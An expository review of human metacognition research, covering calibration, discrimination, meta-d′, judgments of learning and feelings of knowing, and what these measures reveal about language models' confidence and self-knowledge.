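# Human metacognition and self-assessment as a comparison for language models

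## What it means to judge one's own performance, and how accuracy is measured

Metacognition means judging and regulating one's own thinking, memory or performance. Examples include a student deciding that she needs to reread a chapter and a witness telling the police that she is fairly sure she recognizes a face. Experimenters have collected such judgments since the early days of laboratory psychology. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes one of the first to do so, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rose together but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". Later research has largely confirmed that people can tell their successes from their failures to some extent but often get it wrong.

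Since about 2023, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, programs such as GPT-5 that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary language. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work and finds no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the word for a model's revision of its own draft, which is only loosely related to what psychologists mean by it. Research on humans offers stricter terms, and measures that apply, with some loss, to anything that gives answers and attaches confidence to them.

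### Monitoring and control

Koriat (2015), in *Metacognition*, gives the usual short definition, "knowing about knowing", and connects it with the framework in Nelson and Narens (1990), *Metamemory*, which splits cognition into two levels. At the object-level a person learns, stores and retrieves things, and the meta-level holds a running model of this activity. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the state of the object-level, and in control it starts, continues or stops something there. Nelson and Narens compare these to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. The relation is one-sided because the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Two department heads who discuss each other's departments also exchange information, but this isn't metacognition because neither is above the other.

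Monitoring can occur without control. Nelson and Narens give the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not interfere with it. An experiment that ends once it has collected a confidence rating measures only monitoring, whether a person or a language model gave the rating.

Studying for an examination involves both. In Nelson and Narens's account, a student first decides how well she needs to learn each item, allowing for what she will forget before the test. She then studies the item until she judges that she knows it that well. In an experiment Nelson and Leonesio published in 1988, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get it right, but they later recalled 49% of the items. Their monitoring may have been inaccurate, if items still fresh in short-term memory felt learned, or they may have lacked the motivation to continue. A recall score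 can't distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason psychologists also ask people for explicit judgments.

Asking people about their own minds had a poor reputation by then. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than trusting the view as early astronomers did. They treat a report such as "I will remember this" as behaviour, which the experimenter compares with an independent measure, the criterion, such as the result of a later test. The report can be useful for prediction without being a true description of any inner process. The same approach suits language models, since one can score a model's confidence against the accuracy of its answers without first deciding whether it has anything like introspection. Servajean and Servajean (2026) take this approach in *Measuring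 (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, and make no claim about whether the models they test monitor themselves or only imitate people who do.

### The kinds of self-judgment

Self-judgments differ in when people make them, how much they cover and what they are about. Nelson and Narens sort them mainly by time. Before study, a person can judge how easy an item will be to learn. During or after study, she can make a judgment of learning, a prediction of whether she will remember the item later. If she cannot recall an answer, she may still have a feeling of knowing it. Experimenters usually test this feeling by checking whether she recognises the answer afterwards. Once she has answered, she can give a confidence judgment about her answer.

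Some self-judgments concern a single item, while a global self-assessment covers a whole skill or test, as when a driver rates his driving or a candidate guesses her score. People also judge different things about themselves, including what they know, how well they have performed, how they will behave, and why they made a choice.

| Judgment | When | Scope | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before study | One item | Speed of learning |
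| Judgment of learning | During or after study | One item | Later recall |
| Feeling of knowing | After a failed recall | One item | Later recognition |
| Confidence judgment | After an answer | One answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Global self-assessment | Before or after a task | A skill or a test | Measured score |
| Prediction of conduct | Before acting | One act or a habit | Observed behaviour |
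| Explanation of a choice | After choosing | One choice | Factors that experimentally changed the choice |

The criterion gets harder to obtain towards the bottom of the table. Researchers can mark an answer with an answer key, but to find out what influenced a choice, they need an experiment in which the supposed influence is present for some people and absent for others.

A person who is accurate at one kind of self-judgment will not necessarily be accurate at another. Nelson and Narens report, with some surprise, that judgments of ease, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, and they suspect that each draws on somewhat different aspects of memory. Saying that someone has "good metacognition" can therefore be misleading. Similarly, a language model's success at rating finished answers is weak evidence that it can predict its own behavior.

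### Calibration and discrimination

The best-developed measures of self-assessment are for confidence in single answers, where "accurate" has two meanings. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

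Suppose someone answers ten questions. She rates her confidence at 90% for five of her answers, and four of those are right. She rates it at 60% for the other five, and two of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Her mean confidence is 75% and her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Computer scientists more often report the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 points and the two groups are the same size, so the error is 0.15. This equals her overconfidence only because she is overconfident in both groups.

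For discrimination, take every pair that consists of one right answer and one wrong answer. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer has the higher rating (four right answers at 90% against three wrong ones at 60%). In 2 pairs the wrong answer has the higher rating. The other 10 are ties. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient, for decades the standard measure in memory research, leaves out the ties and takes the difference between agreeing and disagreeing pairs as a share of their sum:

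gamma = (12 − 2) / (12 + 2) = 0.71

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the ratings carry no information about which answers are right.

The area under the type 2 ROC curve uses the same pairs. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve from signal detection theory, and "type 2" means that it concerns judgments about one's own answers rather than the task itself (type 1). To draw the curve, one picks a cut-off on the confidence scale and plots the share of right answers rated above it against the share of wrong answers rated above it, then repeats this for other cut-offs. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here that is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or 0.71. Gamma rounds to the same number by coincidence, but the two measures use different scales. For the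 area, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If we subtract 15 points from every rating, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 45%. Mean confidence falls to 60%, and the overall overconfidence disappears. Gamma and the area stay the same because the order of the ratings has not changed. The calibration error drops only to 0.05, because the upper group is now 5 points underconfident and the lower group is 5 points overconfident.

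Calibration and discrimination can occur almost entirely without each other. A person who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, in which someone gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Those ratings discriminate perfectly, but a listener who took "99%" at face value would trust every wrong answer.

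Some studies report one number that mixes the two. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. Fleming and Lau give its decomposition into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the variance of the outcomes, accuracy × (1 − accuracy). C is the mean squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. R, the resolution, is the mean squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. In the example, O is 0.24, C is 0.025 and R is 0.04, so the Brier score, O + C − R, is 0.225. Taking 15 points off each rating reduces C to 0.0025 and doesn't change R, so the score falls to 0.2025. The Brier score may therefore improve even if the person gets no better at picking out her own errors. It may also improve because the questions were easier, which can lower O.

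Sensible people sometimes have reason to be poorly calibrated. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that when some errors are more harmful than others, the best policy can be to state more or less confidence than one's success rate supports. For example, a doctor who especially wants to avoid confident mistakes has reason to sound less sure than she is. Calibration scores are most informative when people have a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe.

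Global self-assessments allow neither measure. If a man rates his memory 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a memory test, he may be unwilling to give himself a low mark, or he may be unable to notice when his memory fails. Fleming and Lau argue that a single rating cannot distinguish these possibilities, and that doing so takes many ratings of separate answers.

### Allowing for how well the task went

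Gamma can change with a person's rating style even when their ability to spot errors stays the same. Subtracting the same amount from every rating, as above, preserves their order and so leaves gamma unchanged. But people with a cautious or boastful style crowd their ratings into one end of the scale, which turns ratings that used to differ into ties. At the extreme, if someone is too modest to rate any answer above the bottom of the scale, gamma can't be calculated because every pair is tied. Fleming and Lau cite simulations by Masson and Rotello in which such habits shifted gamma enough to create an apparent difference between groups. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer the type 2 ROC area, which in theory doesn't have this problem.

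Both measures share a more serious fault, which is that they rise when the task gets easier. The explanation comes from signal detection theory. Take a task in which a subject has to say whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Let H be the share of positive sentences that the subject correctly calls positive, and F the share of negative sentences that the subject wrongly calls positive. Then

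d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, the two z values are about 1 and −1, and d′ is about 2. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence. The evidence from positive sentences scatters around one mean and the evidence from negative sentences around a lower one, and d′ is the distance between the means. The subject says "positive" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

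An ideal observer would base confidence on how far the evidence lies from that cut-off. When d′ is 0, the two distributions coincide, so every right answer is a lucky guess and even perfect self-monitoring could not distinguish it from a wrong one. As d′ grows, right answers come increasingly from evidence far beyond the cut-off, while errors still come mostly from evidence just on the wrong side of it. For an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer, the type 2 area is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% of answers right) and about 0.80 when d′ is 2 (84% right), even though the observer uses the evidence equally well in both cases. A fair comparison of raw discrimination between a person and a more accurate model therefore has to match their accuracy or allow for the difference.

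Maniscalco and Lau devised the usual allowance. For each value of d′ the theory implies one ideal type 2 curve, once the subject's leaning towards one answer is fixed, and these curves do not overlap. One can therefore take the curve that a subject's confidence ratings actually produced and look up the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced it. That value is meta-d′. It has the same units as d′, so the two can form a ratio:

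metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

The M-ratio divides the d′ implied by a subject's confidence ratings by the d′ of their answers. A subject with a d′ of 2 whose ratings follow the curve expected at a d′ of 1 has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as accurate as the evidence behind the answers allowed. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence was lost before the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when the subject receives more information between the answer and the rating.

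Servajean and Servajean applied the correction to three 2025 language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models did three two-choice tasks: the positive-or-negative task, telling spoken from written sentences, and detecting whether someone had deleted a "the". Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings were informative on every task but always fell short of ideal. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the raw type 2 area differed significantly between tasks, but the M-ratio did not. Across all models and tasks, the area followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral on spoken and written sentences had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower area, in line with its lower d′. Servajean and Servajean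 chose that pairing to show that the two measures can disagree. The measures mostly agreed when comparing models on the same task, but the raw area is misleading when difficulty varies.

The M-ratio is less affected by task difficulty than uncorrected measures are, but it is still imperfect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, the uncorrected measures rose by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing, which overcorrects much more (0.58). The M-ratio also rose by 0.27 when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to look more confident, which a pure measure of ability should not do. The type 2 area, which has a reputation for being free of bias,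 rose by 0.51 after the same recoding.

Its worst result was for stability. When the same 70 people were tested on different days, the reliability of the M-ratio was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and only 0.42 with 400, where 1 would mean that people kept their exact scores. Only one of the data sets allowed this test, and even d′ was far from perfectly stable in it. Still, rankings of individuals by metacognitive efficiency from a single session deserve little trust. Averages over many people, or over the thousands of trials possible with a model, are more reliable.

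Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, found that the M-ratio also varies with response caution, meaning how much evidence a person gathers before committing to an answer. The pattern appeared in simulations, in volunteers told to favour speed or accuracy, and in four data sets from people given no instructions about speed. Two people who monitor themselves equally well can therefore get different M-ratios because one gathers less evidence before answering.

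Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a newer alternative, which measures how much information, in the technical sense, a confidence report carries about whether the answer was right. Rahnev finds that no measure is best on every count. The M-ratio remains a reasonable default for two-choice tasks, but most questions people ask language models are not two-choice tasks. Researchers can still mark open-ended answers right or wrong and compute the ratio, but its assumptions may then fail, and some decline to use it there. Studies of models therefore tend to report the type 2 area and the expected calibration error, which have to be read alongside accuracy.

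### Where a model's confidence comes from

In an experiment, a person's rating is the only record of their confidence. With a language model, the experimenter can choose how to measure confidence, and that choice affects the result.

The method closest to the human procedure is verbalised confidence, which means asking the model how sure it is. The model answers the question and then gives a number such as "70%" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

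Researchers can also read a model's confidence from its output probabilities. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence, without asking the model how confident it is. This works less well for open-ended answers, because the probability is split among the many ways to word a correct answer. Steyvers and Peters describe a way around this problem called p(true), from 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues. The model first writes an answer. The experimenter then shows it that answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "true" as the confidence score. Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

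Steyvers and Peters regard verbalised confidence as the real test of metacognition in a model, because an outside observer has to infer the uncertainty with the other methods. They compare those methods to animal experiments in which a rat shows its confidence by how long it will wait for a reward. The p(true) method is harder to classify, because the model evaluates an answer even if it never states a degree of confidence.

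The methods can disagree about the same answer. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies have consistently found that token probabilities follow a model's accuracy from question to question better than its stated confidence does. They cite 2023 work by Xiong and colleagues on models that have since been superseded, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Such a gap means that a model's computations can contain information about likely errors that the model doesn't put into words. Liu and colleagues note that post-training, the further training that shapes a model's answers after its initial learning from text, can change the probabilities, and with them the connection between a model's internal uncertainty and what it says.

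A score for a model's self-knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenter obtained the model's confidence. Steyvers and Peters report type 2 areas of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4.1 mini side by side. The GPT-3.5 score comes from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while the GPT-4.1 mini score comes from the confidence the model stated on short trivia questions, after extra training in stating it. The two scores are illustrations and can't be used to rank the models.

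## Judgments of learning: predicting what one will remember

A student who closes her textbook because she thinks she knows the chapter is acting on a judgment of learning. She hasn't taken the exam yet, so she has no answer to inspect. She has to estimate both what she remembers now and how much of it she will retain. Psychologists have studied these judgments mainly with lists of word pairs.

### The word-pair experiment

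*When Memory and Metamemory Align* describes the usual procedure. Participants study word pairs such as "mother–child", one at a time. For each pair, they rate how likely they are to remember the second word, the target, when they later see only the first. In the final test, they see the first word of each pair and try to recall the target. The experimenter then has each person's predictions and a record of which targets they recalled.

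These lists are enough to measure both calibration and discrimination. For discrimination, researchers usually compute gamma separately for each person. They have to exclude anyone who remembers everything or nothing, because gamma compares remembered items with forgotten ones. This is a minor problem with human participants but a serious one with language models.

### Why waiting makes predictions more accurate

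In 1991 Nelson and Dunlosky asked people to predict their recall of some word pairs immediately after studying them and of others a short while later. The immediate judgments predicted recall rather poorly, but the delayed ones were extremely accurate. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* describes an experiment in which people saw either the whole pair ("ocean–tree") or only the first word ("ocean–?") while judging, with and without a delay. Their judgments were far more accurate when they saw only the first word after a delay than in any other condition.

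The effect has held up well. Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018), in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children*, cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber in which the mean gamma was 0.42 for immediate judgments and 0.77 for delayed ones. When a person gave different ratings to a word she later remembered and one she forgot, a gamma of 0.42 means that the remembered word had the higher rating about 71% of the time, and a gamma of 0.77 means about 88%. Dunlosky and Nelson (1994) found the advantage of delayed judgments whether people learned by rote or by forming a mental image, and whether they studied a pair once or repeatedly.

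Nelson and Dunlosky explained the effect by the two kinds of memory a judgment can draw on. Just after study, the target is still in short-term memory, where it is easy to retrieve but soon lost. A few minutes later it is no longer there, so if the first word still brings the target to mind, the target must have come from long-term memory, which the final test also draws on. Most of their participants reported silently trying to recall the target before giving a delayed rating.

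Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, accepted that people test themselves in this way but argued that the test itself changes what they remember, because recalling something after a delay is good practice. Suppose a woman silently tries to recall ten targets and succeeds with six. She gives those six high ratings, and recalling them makes them easier to recall again. The other four get low ratings and no practice. By the final test, the two groups differ more in how easily she can recall them than they would have if she hadn't been asked for ratings. Her gamma goes up, although she may have no better insight into her memory.

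Nelson and Dunlosky replied the same year, in *How Shall We Explain the Delayed-Judgment-Of-Learning Effect?*, that three kinds of data did not fit this account and that one replicated finding contradicted its core assumption. They also conceded that nobody yet had an adequate explanation.

Later experimenters tried to give recalled and unrecalled targets equal practice. Just after each judgment, they showed some of the complete pairs again for two seconds, so that targets a student had failed to recall also got a second study. For these pairs, the gamma for delayed judgments was 0.53, against 0.76 for pairs that students did not see again, and it was no longer reliably higher than the gamma for immediate judgments. Among pairs with delayed judgments, seeing the pair again reliably improved recall only for those with low ratings. Spellman and Bjork's account predicts this pattern. But the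 result is not decisive, because an account on which delay improves monitoring could also predict the drop in accuracy. A student who gives a low rating because she cannot recall the target has made a sound forecast from the current state of her memory, and showing her the answer afterward makes that forecast less accurate.

If delayed judgments were powerful practice, we might also expect them to raise total recall. *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?* cites a meta-analysis that found recall was only 0.08 standard deviations higher after delayed judgments than after immediate ones. This is weak evidence against Spellman and Bjork, because practicing only the words a person can already recall may not add much to her total.

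Some researchers also suspected that delay merely changes how people use the rating scale. In *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, Weaver and Kelemen (1997) noted that immediate ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, while more than half of delayed ratings fall at its ends. Their simulations suggested that this shift contributes very little to the effect.

Both sides of the main dispute agree that people try to recall the target and base their rating on the result. They disagree about how much of the 0.77 reflects insight and how much arises because the attempt changes the memory. Both probably contribute. On either account, students can better judge what to restudy if they wait a while and cover the answers.

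### Inferring memorability from cues

Koriat argued in 1997 that people make these judgments by inferring how memorable something is from the available evidence, not by directly reading the strength of the memory. On his cue-utilisation account, some cues belong to the material, such as how closely two words are related. Others come from the conditions of study, such as how often a pair appears, or from the person's own experience, such as how readily the target comes to mind. Judgments are accurate to the extent that these cues correlate with whatever determines later recall.

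The account explains the delay effect well, because whether someone can recall a word after a few minutes is a much better cue than how familiar it feels a second after reading it. *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* adds that immediate judgments also rest on people's prior beliefs about memory, while delayed ones rest mainly on the experience of trying to recall.

The best evidence that people infer these predictions comes from cues that change the prediction without changing the memory. Rhodes and Castel (2008) found that people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but did not. If the predictions measured memory strength directly, the size of the letters should not have affected them. Other laboratories took up the font-size illusion, and Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018), in *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*,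 pooled 28 experiments that compared large and small print. The cause of the illusion is less clear. Large words may feel easier to read, or people may believe that large print is easier to remember. Koriat's account allows for either.

Doing the task does not seem to remove the illusion. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* reviews studies in which people still failed to adjust their ratings of individual items after doing the task. People also failed to adjust their ratings of upside-down words, which they remember better than upright ones.

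People also fail to allow for changes in their memory over time. In experiments published in 2004, Koriat, Bjork, Sheffer and Bar asked different groups to predict their recall at different delays. Groups expecting an immediate test and groups expecting one much later made similar predictions, though recall fell steeply with time. In 2009, Kornell and Bjork found that people who knew they would study a list again predicted much less improvement than they later showed. Kornell and Bjork called this tendency to assume that memory will stay the same a stability bias.

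*I remember it now, so I'll remember it later* reports a related result. When participants took both an immediate and a delayed test, their judgments tracked the immediate test clearly better than the delayed one. Unexpectedly, they also predicted their long-term recall less accurately than people who had not taken the immediate test. Successfully recalling something moments after studying it may make the memory seem more secure than it is. Trying to recall a word is therefore not always a good guide to later memory, and much depends on how long one waits before trying.

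When people study and take a test on the same list several times, their recall improves faster than their predictions, so they become underconfident. Their calibration gets worse, but Koriat, Maayan and colleagues (2006) point out that gamma, which measures discrimination, rises steadily. Whether practice makes people better or worse at judging their learning therefore depends on the measure. Koriat's 1997 account suggests that people give too little weight to the number of times they have studied something, so their average prediction lags behind their recall, but that each round also gives them fresh evidence about which pairs they find hard. Dunlosky and Nelson saw similar neglect of study conditions when spacing out the repetitions of a pair raised recall but not immediate judgments.

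### When the judgment changes the learning

The dispute over delayed judgments raised the possibility that asking people to predict their memory also changes it, and immediate judgments can do this too. According to *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?*, making immediate judgments improved recall in some experiments, had no effect in others, and impaired it in a few. It cites a meta-analysis that found no significant effect overall, but a gain of 0.32 standard deviations for related word pairs and none for unrelated pairs. One plausible reason is that rating a related pair draws attention to the link between its words, which then helps at the test. However, *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* describes the conditions under which these judgments help or harm memory as poorly understood.

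To measure how well people learn when they aren't asked for predictions, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison group that studies the same list without making any. A test of a language model needs the same kind of comparison if the model's prediction is still in the text it reads when it answers, since the prediction may influence the answer.

### Language models as judges of what people will remember

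*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared people with three OpenAI models, using versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024. The study used 45 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair was a "garden-path" sentence, which misleads the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." The first sentence either fitted the second ("Bill has chronic alcoholism.") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf.").

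The final sample had 78 people, each of whom read 22 of the pairs. After each pair, they rated how related the sentences were and then how memorable the second one was, both from 1 to 10. Afterwards they saw 44 garden-path sentences, half of them new, and indicated which they recognised. The models gave the same two ratings for all 45 pairs, and Huff and Ulakci sampled each model 100 times per pair in each context. The models took no memory test. Huff and Ulakci scored both the people's and the models' memorability ratings against the people's recognition.

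The slopes below show how strongly the ratings predicted recognition, with 95% intervals in brackets. A slope of 0 means no relationship.

| Source of ratings | Fitting context | Unfitting context |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
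| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Only the human slopes differ significantly from zero, but they do so narrowly, and their intervals overlap widely with those of the models. The data therefore show no detectable link between the models' ratings and human recognition, but they don't show that people predict reliably better. Recognition is also hard to predict. Thiede and Dunlosky, in *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, found that judgments of learning predict recognition less well than recall. When Hughes and colleagues gave 11- and 12-year-olds a multiple-choice recognition test, the mean gamma was only 0.16 for children who had just read the pairs twice, even though they made their judgments after a delay.

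A more basic difficulty is that the people and the models were doing different tasks. A participant rated a sentence she had just read and was tested on her own memory of it. She might know that she had been distracted, or that the sentence reminded her of a relative. A model had no information about her, so its ratings could at best reflect how memorable the sentence is for readers in general. A fair human comparison would score one person's ratings against another person's memory.

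Huff and Ulakci's study measured how well three older models could predict what human readers would remember. Some later summaries wrongly present it as a test of whether models can predict their own memory. The abstract somewhat encourages this reading by referring to shortcomings in the models' "self-monitoring", but Huff and Ulakci acknowledge in the limitations that human judgments of learning refer to the self and that the models' ratings have no such basis.

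Newer models are also poor at predicting what people will remember. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each read one version of a fictional biography and answer questions after the text was removed. Without special measures, leading models behaved as if human readers would remember everything. The best results came from a small model, Llama 3 8B, when it could keep only four short notes on each text and had to answer from those. Its scores then correctly predicted which of two documents people had remembered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

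### What a model's own judgment of learning would be

To make the equivalent of a human judgment of learning, a model would have to take in some material, predict whether it will be able to produce that material later, and then take a test that it might fail. The meaning of "later" depends on whether the material is in the model's context window, which is the text it can consult while it writes an answer, or in its weights, which are the numerical values that training adjusts.

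Language models often forget too little of what is in their context window to make predicting their recall a useful test. Wang and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the models were close to perfect on all of them. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, whereas every model could repeat twenty. A model with such good recall could predict "I will remember all of it" every time and be well calibrated without any monitoring. Gamma would be undefined because there would be no failures.

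Asking the models to imitate a forgetful human does not solve the problem. It had small and inconsistent effects in most of the tasks, and even where scores fell, the models' mistakes did not resemble people's. When people got a digit sequence wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time. When Wang and colleagues reminded models of human memory limits, the models' wrong answers had the right length 87% of the time, often because they reproduced the whole sequence with one or two digits changed. A model's prediction about such mistakes would be about how it imitates a forgetful human, and would reveal little about its memory.

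The four-note arrangement is more promising, because the model actually loses the original text. An experimenter could ask the model, after it has written its notes, which questions it expects to answer correctly, and then compare the predictions with the results. Wang and colleagues did not ask for such predictions. Very long texts could also be used, since models sometimes fail to find information in them, but the text is still available, so the failure is more like that of a reader searching badly through an open book.

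Knowledge in the weights is closer to human long-term memory in one respect, because the model has to answer without the source in front of it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate context, asked whether they knew the answers. They measured discrimination with a version of d′ that compares how often a model claimed to know the answers it got right with how often it claimed to know those it got wrong. A score of 0 is chance. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Gemini answered about 93% of the questions correctly and claimed to know the answers to about 96%, so its overall confidence was nearly right, but its claims separated what it knew from what it didn't less well than the other models' claims did.

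Park and colleagues also trained a model on fictional facts, which it could not have met before. They then trained it on ordinary trivia to make its claims of knowledge match its answers. This also improved its judgments about the fictional facts, even though it had never had to say whether it knew them. The experimenters control what the model learns, as in a word-pair study, but the model makes no prediction during learning. Its weights also do not change between the claim and the answer, so it cannot forget anything in between. To test judgments of learning, an experimenter would teach a model new facts, ask which it will still know later, train it on other material that may displace them, and then test it. Without that further training, the model is judging whether it can produce an answer now, which is closer to a feeling of knowing.

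## Feelings of knowing, and whether they reveal more than a question's general difficulty

A person who cannot name the capital of Australia may still be sure that she would recognize it in a list. This is called a feeling of knowing. Researchers have asked how often these feelings are right and where they come from. They have also asked whether the feelings reveal anything about the person herself, since a stranger could make a fair guess about what she would recognize just by knowing which questions most people can answer.

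### Recall, judgment and recognition

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the procedure that most later experiments follow. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each question they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer, and a multiple-choice test then shows whether they do. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling is a relatively accurate indicator of what memory holds. He also thought that a reliable feeling of knowing helps people decide whether to keep searching their memory or stop and learn the answer instead.

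Many experiments have since confirmed that these judgments are more accurate than chance, though Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes their accuracy as far from perfect. People fail to recognise many answers they felt they knew, and recognise many they felt they did not. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, found a mean gamma of 0.28 among 168 students, which means that when a student later got one answer right and another wrong, she had ranked the right one higher about 64% of the time.

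Delayed judgments of learning are much more accurate, but the comparison is biased against feelings of knowing. Hart's procedure removes every question a person can already answer, and success is easiest to predict on those questions. The multiple-choice test also adds noise, because people sometimes guess right. Partly for this reason, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used other tests to check whether the feeling predicted which answers people would relearn after a brief look and how long an answer had to flash on a screen before people could identify it.

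Removing the answered questions also reveals to people when they were wrong, so their ratings may partly reflect that hint. Koriat gives the example of a question about the tiny principality between France and Spain. If a student says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If she says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely she is to recognise the answer, and she can infer that she was wrong.

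The tip-of-the-tongue state is narrower than a feeling of knowing. A person in that state feels that the word is about to come to her, often while parts of it keep coming to mind, whereas someone with a feeling of knowing may expect only to recognise the answer if she sees it. Both depend on the question as well as the person. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 62 word definitions to 56 people and sorted each response into one of nine memory states. Some definitions produced tip-of-the-tongue states more often than others, and these differences were fairly reliable (0.62).

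### Sensing the answer or inferring that one has it

Hart supposed that memory has a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't recall it. Koriat compares this idea to the directory on a computer disk, which lets a user see that a file exists without opening it. If people had such a directory, their feelings of knowing would depend on whether the right answer was stored, regardless of what else came to mind during the search.

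The rival accounts hold that people infer that they know the answer, as the cue-utilisation account holds for judgments of learning. One possible cue is how familiar the question seems. Schwartz and Metcalfe tested this with word pairs in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992). They made some first words more familiar by having people rate their pleasantness beforehand, which raised feelings of knowing but not recall. Having people generate the second word of a pair, rather than read it, improved recall but left feelings of knowing unchanged. If feelings of knowing came from a monitor that detects stored answers, generating the second word should have raised them, and rating the first word should not have.

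Schwartz and Metcalfe's third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, gave less clear-cut results, because feelings of knowing also rose when people had recently seen the answer. They ran a fourth to correct problems with the third, and concluded that feelings of knowing depend on the familiarity of the cue rather than the retrievability of the answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter similarly concluded that people's first reaction to a question comes from familiarity with its terms, not from an early glimpse of the answer.

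Koriat proposed another cue, the amount of information that comes to mind during the search. A failed search usually turns up something, such as part of a name or a related fact. On his accessibility account, the feeling of knowing is stronger when more information comes to mind and when it comes more easily, whether or not it is correct. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what people retrieve is correct.

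Koriat (1995) tested feelings of knowing with general-knowledge questions that differed in how often they brought any answer to mind and how often that answer was correct. The feelings were stronger for questions that brought more answers to mind, regardless of whether people later recognised the right one. Stronger feelings went with better recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly correct, but this relationship disappeared or reversed when they were mostly wrong. If feelings of knowing came from checking a directory of stored answers, they should not fail in this way. However, wrong information may not always strengthen the feeling as much as correct information does. In at least one later experiment, feelings of knowing rose with the amount of correct partial knowledge but did not rise in the same way with incorrect knowledge.

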